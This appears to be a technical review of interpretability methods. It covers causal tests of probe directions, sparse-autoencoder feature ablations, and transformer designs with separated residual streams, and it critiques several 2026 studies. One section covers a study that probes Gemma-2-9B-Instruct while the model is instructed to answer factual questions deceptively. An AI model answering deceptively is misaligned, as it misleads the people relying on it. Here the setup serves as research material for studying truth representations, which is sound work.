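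These results are compatible if the two interventions tested different components that read the stream. The probes read the stream after the last layer, and the researchers apparently removed the directions there too. By then both heads have finished attending, and only the unembedding still reads the stream. Depth would be useful earlier, when a head could match depths to find the bracket to close, which is the latest one that brought the string to its current depth. Once the head has copied that bracket's type to the current position, the model no longer needs the depth.

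The evidence that attention uses these directions is weaker than the large drops in accuracy suggest, because no random control is reported for the queries and keys. Removing 8 random dimensions from the stream nearly halved accuracy, so removing 8 random dimensions from the queries and keys might also have reduced it sharply. The intervention also removes too much, because it deletes everything in a query along the mapped directions, including what other parts of the stream contribute there. A cleaner test would remove depth and distance from the stream only where it enters the second layer's queries and keys, and compare this with removing random subspaces of the same size.

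Masking the head's attention to the right bracket, the paper's main contrast, lowered accuracy by 96.7 points, while masking a random connection lowered it by 1.4. This shows that the model must fetch something from that position, but not how the head finds the position, so it isn't evidence against a role for depth. Another model did the matching in its first layer, so the right place for the cut can differ even between training runs.

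### The clearest layer may not be the one in use

Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, examined how Llama-3-8B-Instruct represents 26 numbers between 1 and 1,000. At the most structured layers, the distances between the numbers' activations followed a logarithmic scale, on which 10 and 20 are as far apart as 100 and 200. Their rank correlation with logarithmic distances was 0.93–0.96, compared with 0.51–0.69 for ordinary numerical differences.

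Cacioli then pushed activations along the direction that best predicted a number's logarithm while the model compared quantities such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight", which it does correctly 78.6% of the time. At layer 5, where the structure is modest, this changed the model's choice probabilities 4.07 times as much as pushing along random directions did. At layer 23, where the structure is clearest, the ratio was only 1.22.

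A likely reason is that the model has already made the comparison by layer 23, but the experiment can't establish this. The probe used 4,096 weights to fit 26 numbers, so it fitted perfectly at every layer, as many other directions would have. Cacioli fitted it on digits in simple statements, while the comparisons used other ways of expressing a number. Even at layer 5, the average shift was only 2.8 percentage points. In Mistral-7B, the ratios were 2.85 at an early layer and 2.29 at the layer with the clearest structure, so the contrast between layers depends heavily on Llama.

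In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) found a similar mismatch for emotion in models that process text, sound and images. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, probes trained on speech or images best recognised emotion in text at layer 27, the last layer. Adding a joy direction there raised the joy score of the model's writing by 0.021, compared with 0.019 for a random direction. Adding joy directions at four earlier layers together raised the score by 0.549.

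The paper describes this as a 26-fold gap, but that figure compares one layer with four. Layer 18 alone gave 0.152, with a confidence interval that just includes zero. The result at layer 27 still makes sense, because no later layer can act on the signal. But choosing an earlier layer won't always help. In MiniCPM-o-4.5, another of the three models, the best layer for steering came after the best layer for reading.

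A probe's performance sometimes doesn't show which layers drive the behaviour. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a probe performed perfectly at all 32 layers of Chameleon-7B, but the causal effect was concentrated around layer 5.

An intervention made in a suitable place can also fade before it reaches the output. In *Stories in Space* (2026), steering with a probe's weights at a single layer had no effect on the model's behaviour. Probes at later layers showed that the change had disappeared within a few layers, which the researchers attribute to self-repair. Steering at a range of layers carried the change through to the output.

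### A helpful signal inside a harmful activation

Early in training, Pythia models temporarily prefer the wrong name in IOI sentences. At step 2,000 of 143,000, Pythia-160m ranks the right name above the repeated one in 31.7% of prompts. The model may detect the repetition and promote the repeated name because of it. A linear classifier could distinguish repeated from non-repeated names at the position of the second mention. To test whether this repetition signal caused the errors, Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, subtracted multiples of the classifier's direction at that position. If it did, accuracy should have risen.

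| Multiple subtracted | Accuracy (%) | Right name's lead (logits) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 31.7 | −0.753 |
| 0.5 | 29.7 | −0.807 |
| 1 | 29.0 | −0.859 |
| 2 | 27.0 | −0.954 |
| 4 | 23.0 | −1.072 |

Accuracy fell instead. Directions from a classifier trained on shuffled labels, random directions perpendicular to the original, and five other random directions all had almost no effect. With 300 prompts, the drop from 31.7% to 29.0% is only eight answers, but it is unlikely to be chance because accuracy declined steadily and barely changed under the controls.

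Replacing the entire activation at the second mention in layers 3 to 5 had the opposite effect. Activations from a prompt without the repetition raised the right name's lead by 0.953 logits, enough to make it positive, and random vectors of the same length raised it by 0.920. Replacing the whole activation shows only the net effect of everything in it. The duplication direction helps slightly, so something else in the original activation harms the answer at this stage of training.

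Dahiya and Blondin found a more convincing cause in 21 heads that copy the repeated name to the output. Replacing these heads' outputs at the final token with averages from prompts without a repeated name raised the right name's lead by 0.804 logits. When they changed only the name the heads read at the first mention, the heads promoted the substituted name instead. In a further comparison, replacing the selected heads' outputs raised the lead by 1.092 logits, while doing the same to each of 200 sets of similar heads never raised it by more than 0.056.

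The duplication signal may do little at this stage because the main head that reads it hasn't developed yet. In the fully trained model, head 8.9 puts 93% of its attention from the final token on the second mention and lowers the logit of that name. At step 2,000 it puts less than 1% there. Copying only the trained head's weights into the early model changed the correct name's lead from −0.753 to +0.849 logits, so the early model's activations must already have contained information that this head could use.

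This doesn't prove that the head uses the duplication direction, since it could also locate the second mention by its position. Subtracting the direction in the early model with the transplanted head would test this. If the head uses the direction, the subtraction should undo much of the improvement.

### A causal direction and its most aligned parts

A direction can pass a causal test and still be difficult to break into parts. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma-2-9B-Instruct as it judged factual statements after being told to answer deceptively. A direction at layer 20 separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98. Removing it flipped 18.1% of the model's answers between "True" and "False".

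The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features to look for the parts that carry this effect. If w is the probe's direction, d_i the direction of feature i and f_i its activation, then

probe score ≈ Σ f_i (w · d_i)

The features were ranked in two ways, by alignment and by gradient sensitivity. Alignment is the size of w · d_i, which ignores how active the feature is. Gradient sensitivity estimates how much a small change in f_i shifts the model's preference for "True" over "False". The two rankings shared only 22 of their top 200 features, though chance would give about two.

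Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped 12.1% of answers. Removing the 16 most aligned features flipped 6.8%, and removing 16 random features flipped 0.7%. A second run gave slightly different flip rates and also measured how much each removal changed the probe's score. It included 16 features chosen by both alignment and activation.

| Features removed | Answers flipped (%) | Relative change in probe score |
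| --- | --- | --- |
| Chosen by alignment and activation | 17.6 | 0.40 |
| High on both rankings | 12.1 | 0.05 |
| Most aligned | 6.1 | 0.16 |
| Most gradient-sensitive | 5.4 | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8 | 0.00 |

A well-aligned feature contributes little to the probe score when it is barely active. A feature with an alignment of 0.9 and an activation of 0.1 adds 0.09, while one with an alignment of 0.3 and an activation of 5 adds 1.5.

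Tiwari and colleagues conclude that the most aligned features mainly affect the probe, and that the features high on both rankings carry two-thirds of the direction's effect. The table doesn't quite support either claim. Removing the most aligned features changed the probe score by only about a sixth, yet flipped a third as many answers as removing the whole direction. Removing the features high on both rankings changed the score by just 5%. Subtracting a feature removes its whole vector, most of which can be perpendicular to the probe's direction w, so these features may flip answers through some other direction. One could check by removing only the part of each feature along w, and then only the rest. The features chosen by alignment and activation are better candidates for carrying the direction's effect, because removing them had a large effect on both the score and the answers.

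It is also unclear whether the features represent truth. In one test the intact model answered "True" to 710 of 800 statements, and only 40% of its answers matched the facts. Removing the features high on both rankings changed 12.1% of the "True" answers to "False" and 4.4% of the "False" answers to "True", and accuracy fell to 33%. Features that make the model more likely to answer "True", whether or not the statement is true, could produce this pattern. Asking the model whether each statement is false would help to distinguish such features from ones that represent truth, because the correct answer for a true statement would then be "False".

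Opposing effects appeared here too. Removing more of the features that ranked high on both lists raised the share of flipped answers to 31% at 96 features. Removing another 30, for a total of 126, lowered it to 10% because those 30 shifted the answers back. Testing only the full set would have made these features seem much less important than they are.

### Information that survives the removal

If a variable can still be decoded after a probe's direction is removed, a null result is weak evidence about whether the model needs that variable. Suppose an activation holds the same value twice, as (y, y), and the probe uses the first coordinate. Removing that coordinate leaves (0, y), and a new probe can still read y from the second. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, found this redundancy in small transformers, recurrent networks and Mamba models, which update a running state instead of using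 attention. After one direction was removed, a newly fitted probe came within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of 60 cases.

A more thorough method, iterative nullspace projection, fits a probe, removes its direction, and repeats this on what remains until no linear probe does better than chance. On two tasks, one of which was to track whether a string so far contains an odd number of ones, removing a single direction reduced the models' performance by at most 4.9%. Removing the whole subspace eliminated 78–98% of their above-chance accuracy in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture. Removing random subspaces of the same size caused a loss of at most 3.9%.

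Much of this reversal was inevitable, because the variable Jiang erased is the answer to the task, and in most of these cases Jiang erased it after the last layer. If no linear probe can decode the answer there, a linear output layer can't easily decode it either.

Jiang's test with bracket depth is more informative because Jiang removed the directions after the first of four layers. Removing 32 of the transformer's 128 dimensions reduced its above-chance accuracy by 83%, compared with 4% for random subspaces. This result doesn't contradict the bracket study by Sharma and colleagues, since Jiang trained the models to output the depth itself.

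In one Mamba model, the erasure reduced the probe's accuracy to chance, but the model still solved the task. Only the output layer, and possibly a final normalisation, came after that point. Either the normalisation made the answer linearly readable again, or the probe did not detect information that the output layer could use.

Nonlinear computation can still recover a variable after linear erasure. For example, a model could store a yes-or-no variable as whether two coordinates have the same sign, which a few neurons can decode even though no linear probe can. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) adds that a model may infer an erased variable from correlated information that remains.

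Nonlinear erasure exists but is harder to verify. After the method in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) erased gender from representations of biographies, three kinds of nonlinear probe did only 0.6 to 3.1 percentage points better than always guessing the more common gender. They could still identify the person's profession with 73–75% accuracy. Other probes might still recover gender, and the layers of a language model may extract it in yet another way.

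A readout can also miss information that drives the behaviour. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) describes function vectors that steer a model even though the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix to intermediate layers, does not reveal their content. The logit lens detects only what the unembedding could read directly, while a function vector can affect the output through the remaining layers.

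### Which test tells the explanations apart?

Refitting the probe is the easiest check, so it makes sense to do it before interpreting any null result. Testing the other explanations requires separate experiments.

| Explanation | Further test | Result that supports it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The removal was incomplete | Refit a linear probe on the edited activations | The new probe still works |
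| The variable is a by-product | Patch what the reader receives from donors that differ in one input at a time | Only the underlying input affects the answer |
| The intervention came at the wrong place or time | Remove the direction from each reader's input, at several layers and training checkpoints | The effect appears at some of them |
| The reader is nonlinear | Compare linear with nonlinear erasure | Only nonlinear erasure changes the behaviour |
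| Opposing effects cancel | Remove the parts separately, then in growing groups | Some parts help and others harm |

More than one explanation can apply to the same variable. In the bracket models, the removal from the stream probably came too late, and it may also have been incomplete.

Nonlinear tests need particular care because a flexible probe may itself compute the variable from inputs that the activation still contains. Running the same probe on a network with random weights, as Darade and Thorat did with linear probes, shows how much the probe can recover without any learned computation. Nonlinear erasure can also mislead, because if the variable can be computed from the task's inputs, hiding it completely may require erasing some of those inputs. The model would then fail even if it had never used the variable.

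## Is the causal test easier when the architecture keeps channels apart?

To test a channel in an ordinary transformer, researchers first have to choose a direction, for example by SVD or with a probe. A poor choice can leave a second copy of the information in place or affect the output through a direction that the model never uses. If the architecture kept channels apart, researchers could cut one by zeroing a whole vector or a single weight. Three designs tested in 2026 keep channels apart in different ways.

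### Separate streams for attention and MLPs

*The Dual-Stream Transformer* (Kerce and Fox, 2026) represents the residual stream as the sum of two vectors. The token stream starts as the token embeddings, and only attention heads write to it. The context stream starts at zero, and only MLPs write to it. Heads compute their queries and keys from the sum, but their values from the token stream alone. In a stricter version, the token stream keeps the original embeddings throughout, and everything the model computes goes into the context stream.

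The design also limits how content moves between heads. It gives each head its own block of coordinates and offers four kinds of matrix for values and outputs. The last column is for eight heads with 64 dimensions each.

| Option | What the matrix can do | Parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identity | pass every block through unchanged | 0 |
| Independent | transform each block, but move nothing between blocks | 32,768 |
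| Kronecker | add multiples of whole blocks to each other | 64 |
| Dense | any linear operation | 262,144 |

With the Kronecker option, the link from one head's block to another's is a single number, and setting it to zero would cut only that link. Kerce and Fox call one head a routing hub because its numbers are large, but this is an interpretation of the weights, not a causal test. Neither the Kronecker option nor independent matrices includes the other, since a Kronecker matrix can't transform the content of a block, although Kerce and Fox rank the Kronecker option as more expressive.

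The restrictions leave out queries and keys, which still come from dense matrices applied to the whole sum. Any earlier component can therefore affect where any later head attends. This is a serious gap, because the match in induction and the choice between names in IOI both depend on channels into queries and keys.

Kerce and Fox trained models with fewer than 30 million parameters on grade-school teaching material. With dense matrices everywhere, the validation loss was 2.42. Kronecker matrices in the attention layers raised it by 2.5%, and independent matrices there raised it by 3.3%. Using independent matrices in both the attention layers and the MLPs raised it by 7.9%. These percentages exclude the effect of splitting the stream, because the dense model already had two streams. In a separate comparison, the split raised the loss from 2.58 to 2.67, and freezing the token stream did not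 raise it further.

A second paper by the same researchers, *Interpretable-by-Design Transformers via Architectural Stream Independence* (Kerce and Fox, 2026), compares separated models with an ordinary transformer on simple children's stories. A frozen token stream with independent attention raised the loss from 1.81 to 1.91, and also making the MLPs independent raised it to 2.10. The separated models also had fewer parameters, which probably explains part of the difference.

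To test the two streams, Kerce and Fox removed each one from a trained model.

| Intervention | Loss |
| --- | --- |
| None | 2.85 |
| Context stream set to zero | 3.12 |
| Token stream replaced with random embeddings | 3.65 |
| Token stream set to zero | 3.89 |

The paper concludes that the two streams have separate functions. This test didn't require choosing a direction, but it still needs a control. The token stream contains the input and everything the heads have written, so removing it was bound to do more damage than removing the other stream. Removing an equally large part of the sum, spread over both streams, would show whether the boundary between them matters. The paper also states that random embeddings did more harm than zeros, but its figures show the opposite.

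In the second paper's more specific test, Kerce and Fox suppressed the heads whose attention depended most on word order, then measured how much less the remaining attention favoured the noun that made sense over a distractor. The standardised effect was −0.158 in the model with a frozen token stream and independent attention, and −0.672 in the ordinary one. They interpret the smaller effect as a sign of cleaner separation. But most of the order-dependent heads were in the last two of six layers in the separated model and in the first two in the ordinary one. Suppressing an early head can disturb every later layer, so depth could account for much of the difference.

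### Separation alone leaves small effects

Even with separate streams, removing a head may have little effect. Kerce (2026), in *Engineering Verifiable Modularity in Transformers via Per-Layer Supervision*, trained two models with frozen token streams. The control learned only from errors in its final prediction. The other also learned from errors in predictions made after every layer, which should push each layer to do useful work of its own. Kerce then zeroed pairs of heads in the last layer. The table gives the average change in the probability of the right answer, in percentage points.

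| Task | Test cases | Control | Trained at every layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capitalisation | 8 | −2.1 | −11.4 |
| Gender of a pronoun | 16 | −0.3 | −2.0 |
| Pronouns that require world knowledge | 50 | +0.05 | +1.15 |

Kerce reports effects 5 to 23 times as large as in the control. The 23 comes from the last row, where the average of 1.15 has a standard error of about 0.9, so the true average could easily be zero. The standard deviation across cases is more informative. It was 6.32 in the model trained at every layer and 0.63 in the control, so the heads clearly affected individual answers more in the first model.

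Kerce attributes the control's small effects to redundancy. This redundancy can't be self-repair by later heads, because there are none after the last layer. Other heads may have performed the same function in parallel, or the control may have performed it elsewhere, since heads with the same number in two separately trained models needn't have the same role. In either case, being able to ablate the chosen heads cleanly didn't make them important.

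### Several parallel residual streams

Hyper-connections replace the single residual stream with several, usually four, each as wide as the original. Unlike the dual-stream design, they are already in use in large models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters, and *Motif 3* (2026). If x_s is the vector in stream s, an attention or MLP layer f reads a weighted sum and writes its output back with another set of weights:

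u = Σ p_s x_s

new x_s = Σ A_st x_t + q_s f(u)

The model computes the reading weights p, the writing weights q and the mixing matrix A separately for each token. In the most common version, A has nonnegative entries and every row and column sums to 1, so repeated mixing can't amplify the signal.

The architecture fixes the boundaries between these streams, so one can remove a whole stream without choosing a basis. One can rotate an ordinary stream freely, whereas the obvious equivalent here is to renumber the streams. But each stream is still a full residual stream that can carry many features, so isolating a signal such as the position of a repeated name would still require finding a direction inside a stream.

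Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, trained a model with 781 million parameters and four streams, then tested the streams in pairs:

1. Run the model normally, storing every stream and fixing the mixing matrices at the values they take in this run.
2. At one layer, set two streams to zero and measure the KL divergence between the new predictions and the original ones.
3. Restore one of the two streams from the stored run and measure the divergence again.
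4. Calculate the recovery:

recovery = 1 − divergence with one stream restored / divergence with both removed

If removing both streams causes a divergence of 2 and restoring one lowers it to 0.5, the recovery is 75%. A pair is redundant if recovery is high whichever stream is restored, asymmetric if it is much higher for one stream than the other, and complementary if it is low for both. The table gives the average recovery over layers, in percent.

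| Pair of streams | First restored | Second restored |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 and 1 | 84.4 | 58.7 |
| 0 and 2 | 80.6 | 74.8 |
| 0 and 3 | 71.1 | 66.5 |
| 1 and 2 | 58.5 | 81.1 |
| 1 and 3 | 66.6 | 82.4 |
| 2 and 3 | 72.8 | 71.5 |

Peng and colleagues call streams 0 and 2 redundant and streams 1 and 3 asymmetric, although the activations in streams 1 and 3 are also similar. They found no complementary pair. Stream 1 recovers less than its partner in every pair, and the gap is wider with streams 0 and 2 than with stream 3, so stream 1 apparently contributes less than the others in general.

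High recovery from restoring either stream doesn't establish redundancy, though, because it can also occur when the streams' effects simply add. Restoring one stream is the same as removing only the other. Suppose two streams push the logits equally far in the same direction and neither can replace the other. Removing both shifts the logits twice as far as removing one. For small shifts, KL divergence grows with the square of the shift, so removing one stream causes a quarter of the divergence that removing both does. The recovery is then 75%, which is about what streams 0 and 2 score. Larger shifts won't follow the square rule exactly. A stricter test would check whether later components respond differently when one stream is missing.

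The model is also weak, trained on only about 3 billion tokens. It passed the knowledge check on 65 of 21,919 factual prompts, so the experiment measures overall changes in its predictions rather than the loss of any particular ability.

### Does each stream have its own role?

Four streams may not take on four different roles. Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov (2026), in *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections*, found that small models mostly read from and write to one stream, which also held most of the recovered interpretable features. The streams start as identical copies, and a small early advantage for one can grow as later layers use it more. Removing the dominant stream from such a model is close to removing the entire residual stream. Starting the streams with slightly different scales made the collapse less severe.

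Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?*, found a different pattern in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, where the dominant stream changes with depth. They measured how many streams a layer effectively uses as 1/Σ p_s², where p_s is the weight on stream s after scaling the weights to add up to 1. For example, weights of 0.6, 0.3, 0.05 and 0.05 give 2.2. The average was 2.0 for reading and 1.8 for writing.

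Zhao and colleagues tested whether two streams are enough by keeping only the largest weights at every layer and rescaling them to preserve their sum. Keeping three weights raised perplexity by 2.4% for reading and 2.7% for writing, but keeping two raised it by 12% and 14%. With only two writing weights, accuracy on grade-school maths problems fell from 95.8% to 58.2%, while accuracy on a broad knowledge test stayed at 85.4%. The third-largest weight is small but evidently matters for some tasks.

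How cleanly one can remove a stream also depends on the mixing matrices. In layers 22 to 42 they are almost identity matrices, so they keep the streams nearly separate. Replacing them with exact identity matrices raised perplexity by only 1.9%, compared with 41% for layers 0 to 21. *Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) also reports learned mixing close to identity. Removing a stream in the earlier layers is less clean because the mixing matrices pass some of its content to the other streams. Even without mixing, a layer can read information from one stream and write it to another.

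### Weights on earlier layers

In a model with block attention residuals, the input to each attention or MLP layer is a weighted average of the embedding, a summary of each completed block of layers, and the current, unfinished block. The weights add up to 1, and anyone can read them while the model runs.

*When Does Routing Become Interpretable?* (Javadov, 2026) tested whether these weights show which sources matter. The model had 600 million parameters and had learned its weights during training. Each of 200 prompts paired names with words, then asked for the word that belonged to one name. The model chose the right word from four candidates 54% of the time.

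Javadov removes a source by mask-and-renormalise ablation, which sets the source's weight to zero and divides the other weights by their sum so that they add up to 1. Removing any source therefore also amplifies the remaining ones. For example, with the average weights in MLP layers, removing the embedding raises the current block's weight from 0.60 to 0.78.

The table compares each source's average weight with how much the log-probability of the right answer fell when Javadov removed that source from all layers of one type.

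| Source | Weight, attention | Effect, attention | Weight, MLP | Effect, MLP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Embedding | 0.195 | 0.13 | 0.228 | 6.38 |
| Older blocks | 0.368 | 1.89 | 0.083 | −0.19 |
| Previous block | 0.099 | 0.02 | 0.085 | 0.06 |
| Current block | 0.338 | 2.44 | 0.603 | 1.25 |

In MLP layers, the embedding has less than half the weight of the current block but about five times its effect. Amplification can't easily explain this, since removing the current block multiplies the other weights by 2.5, while removing the embedding multiplies them by only 1.3. A weight doesn't measure the length of the source's vector or how strongly the layer responds to it.

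Averaging probably widens the gap between weight and effect. Nearly all of the embedding's effect comes from the first third of the layers, where few other sources are available, but the table averages the embedding's weight over every layer. Javadov also measured the weights only at the last token of prompts the model got right, whereas the ablation evidently covers all tokens. Comparing weights and effects layer by layer, over the same tokens, would show how much of the gap remains.

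The previous block has a weight of nearly 0.1 but almost no effect. It may be unused, or other sources may supply the same information, as Javadov acknowledges. Removing it together with the older blocks would help distinguish these explanations.

### Do the findings carry over to ordinary transformers?

One might hope to convert an ordinary transformer into one of these designs and read off its channels. Javadov's control shows why this can fail. An ordinary model of the same size, loaded into the software for block attention residuals, also displays weights on its sources. But a fixed formula sets them:

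weight of the current block = e³ / (S − 1 + e³)

Here S is the number of sources, and the remaining weight is divided equally among the other sources. The formula predicts an average of 0.840 for the current block, which matches the value the software displayed. Removing any of the other sources barely changed the answers. These weights describe the conversion and contain no information about how the original model works.

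Adding streams to a trained model has a similar problem, because the new streams begin as copies of the original. *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (Agarwal, Maitri and colleagues, 2026) added streams to a text encoder and trained it to search documents both by exact words and by meaning. The streams stayed very similar at every depth when all of them served both goals, and diverged only in the final layers when each goal had its own streams. The new training created this division, so it isn't evidence that the original encoder had one.

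A model can also behave differently without any change to its original weights. Oldenburg, de Kam and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections for Parameter-Efficient Finetuning*, froze a one-billion-parameter language model and trained only how its layers read from and wrote to four added streams. Its loss on new examples of the fine-tuning data fell from 2.00 to 1.33. An ablation in the converted model would test the new routing along with the old components.

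A model trained from the start with separate channels may also organise the same task differently. In the models trained on children's stories, Kerce and Fox looked for heads that attend from a pronoun to the noun it refers to. The best head in the separated model was head 3 of layer 4, which attended to the right noun in 48.3% of cases. Head 3 of layer 4 in the ordinary transformer did so in only 6.9% of cases, but a head in its layer 1 reached 46.9%.
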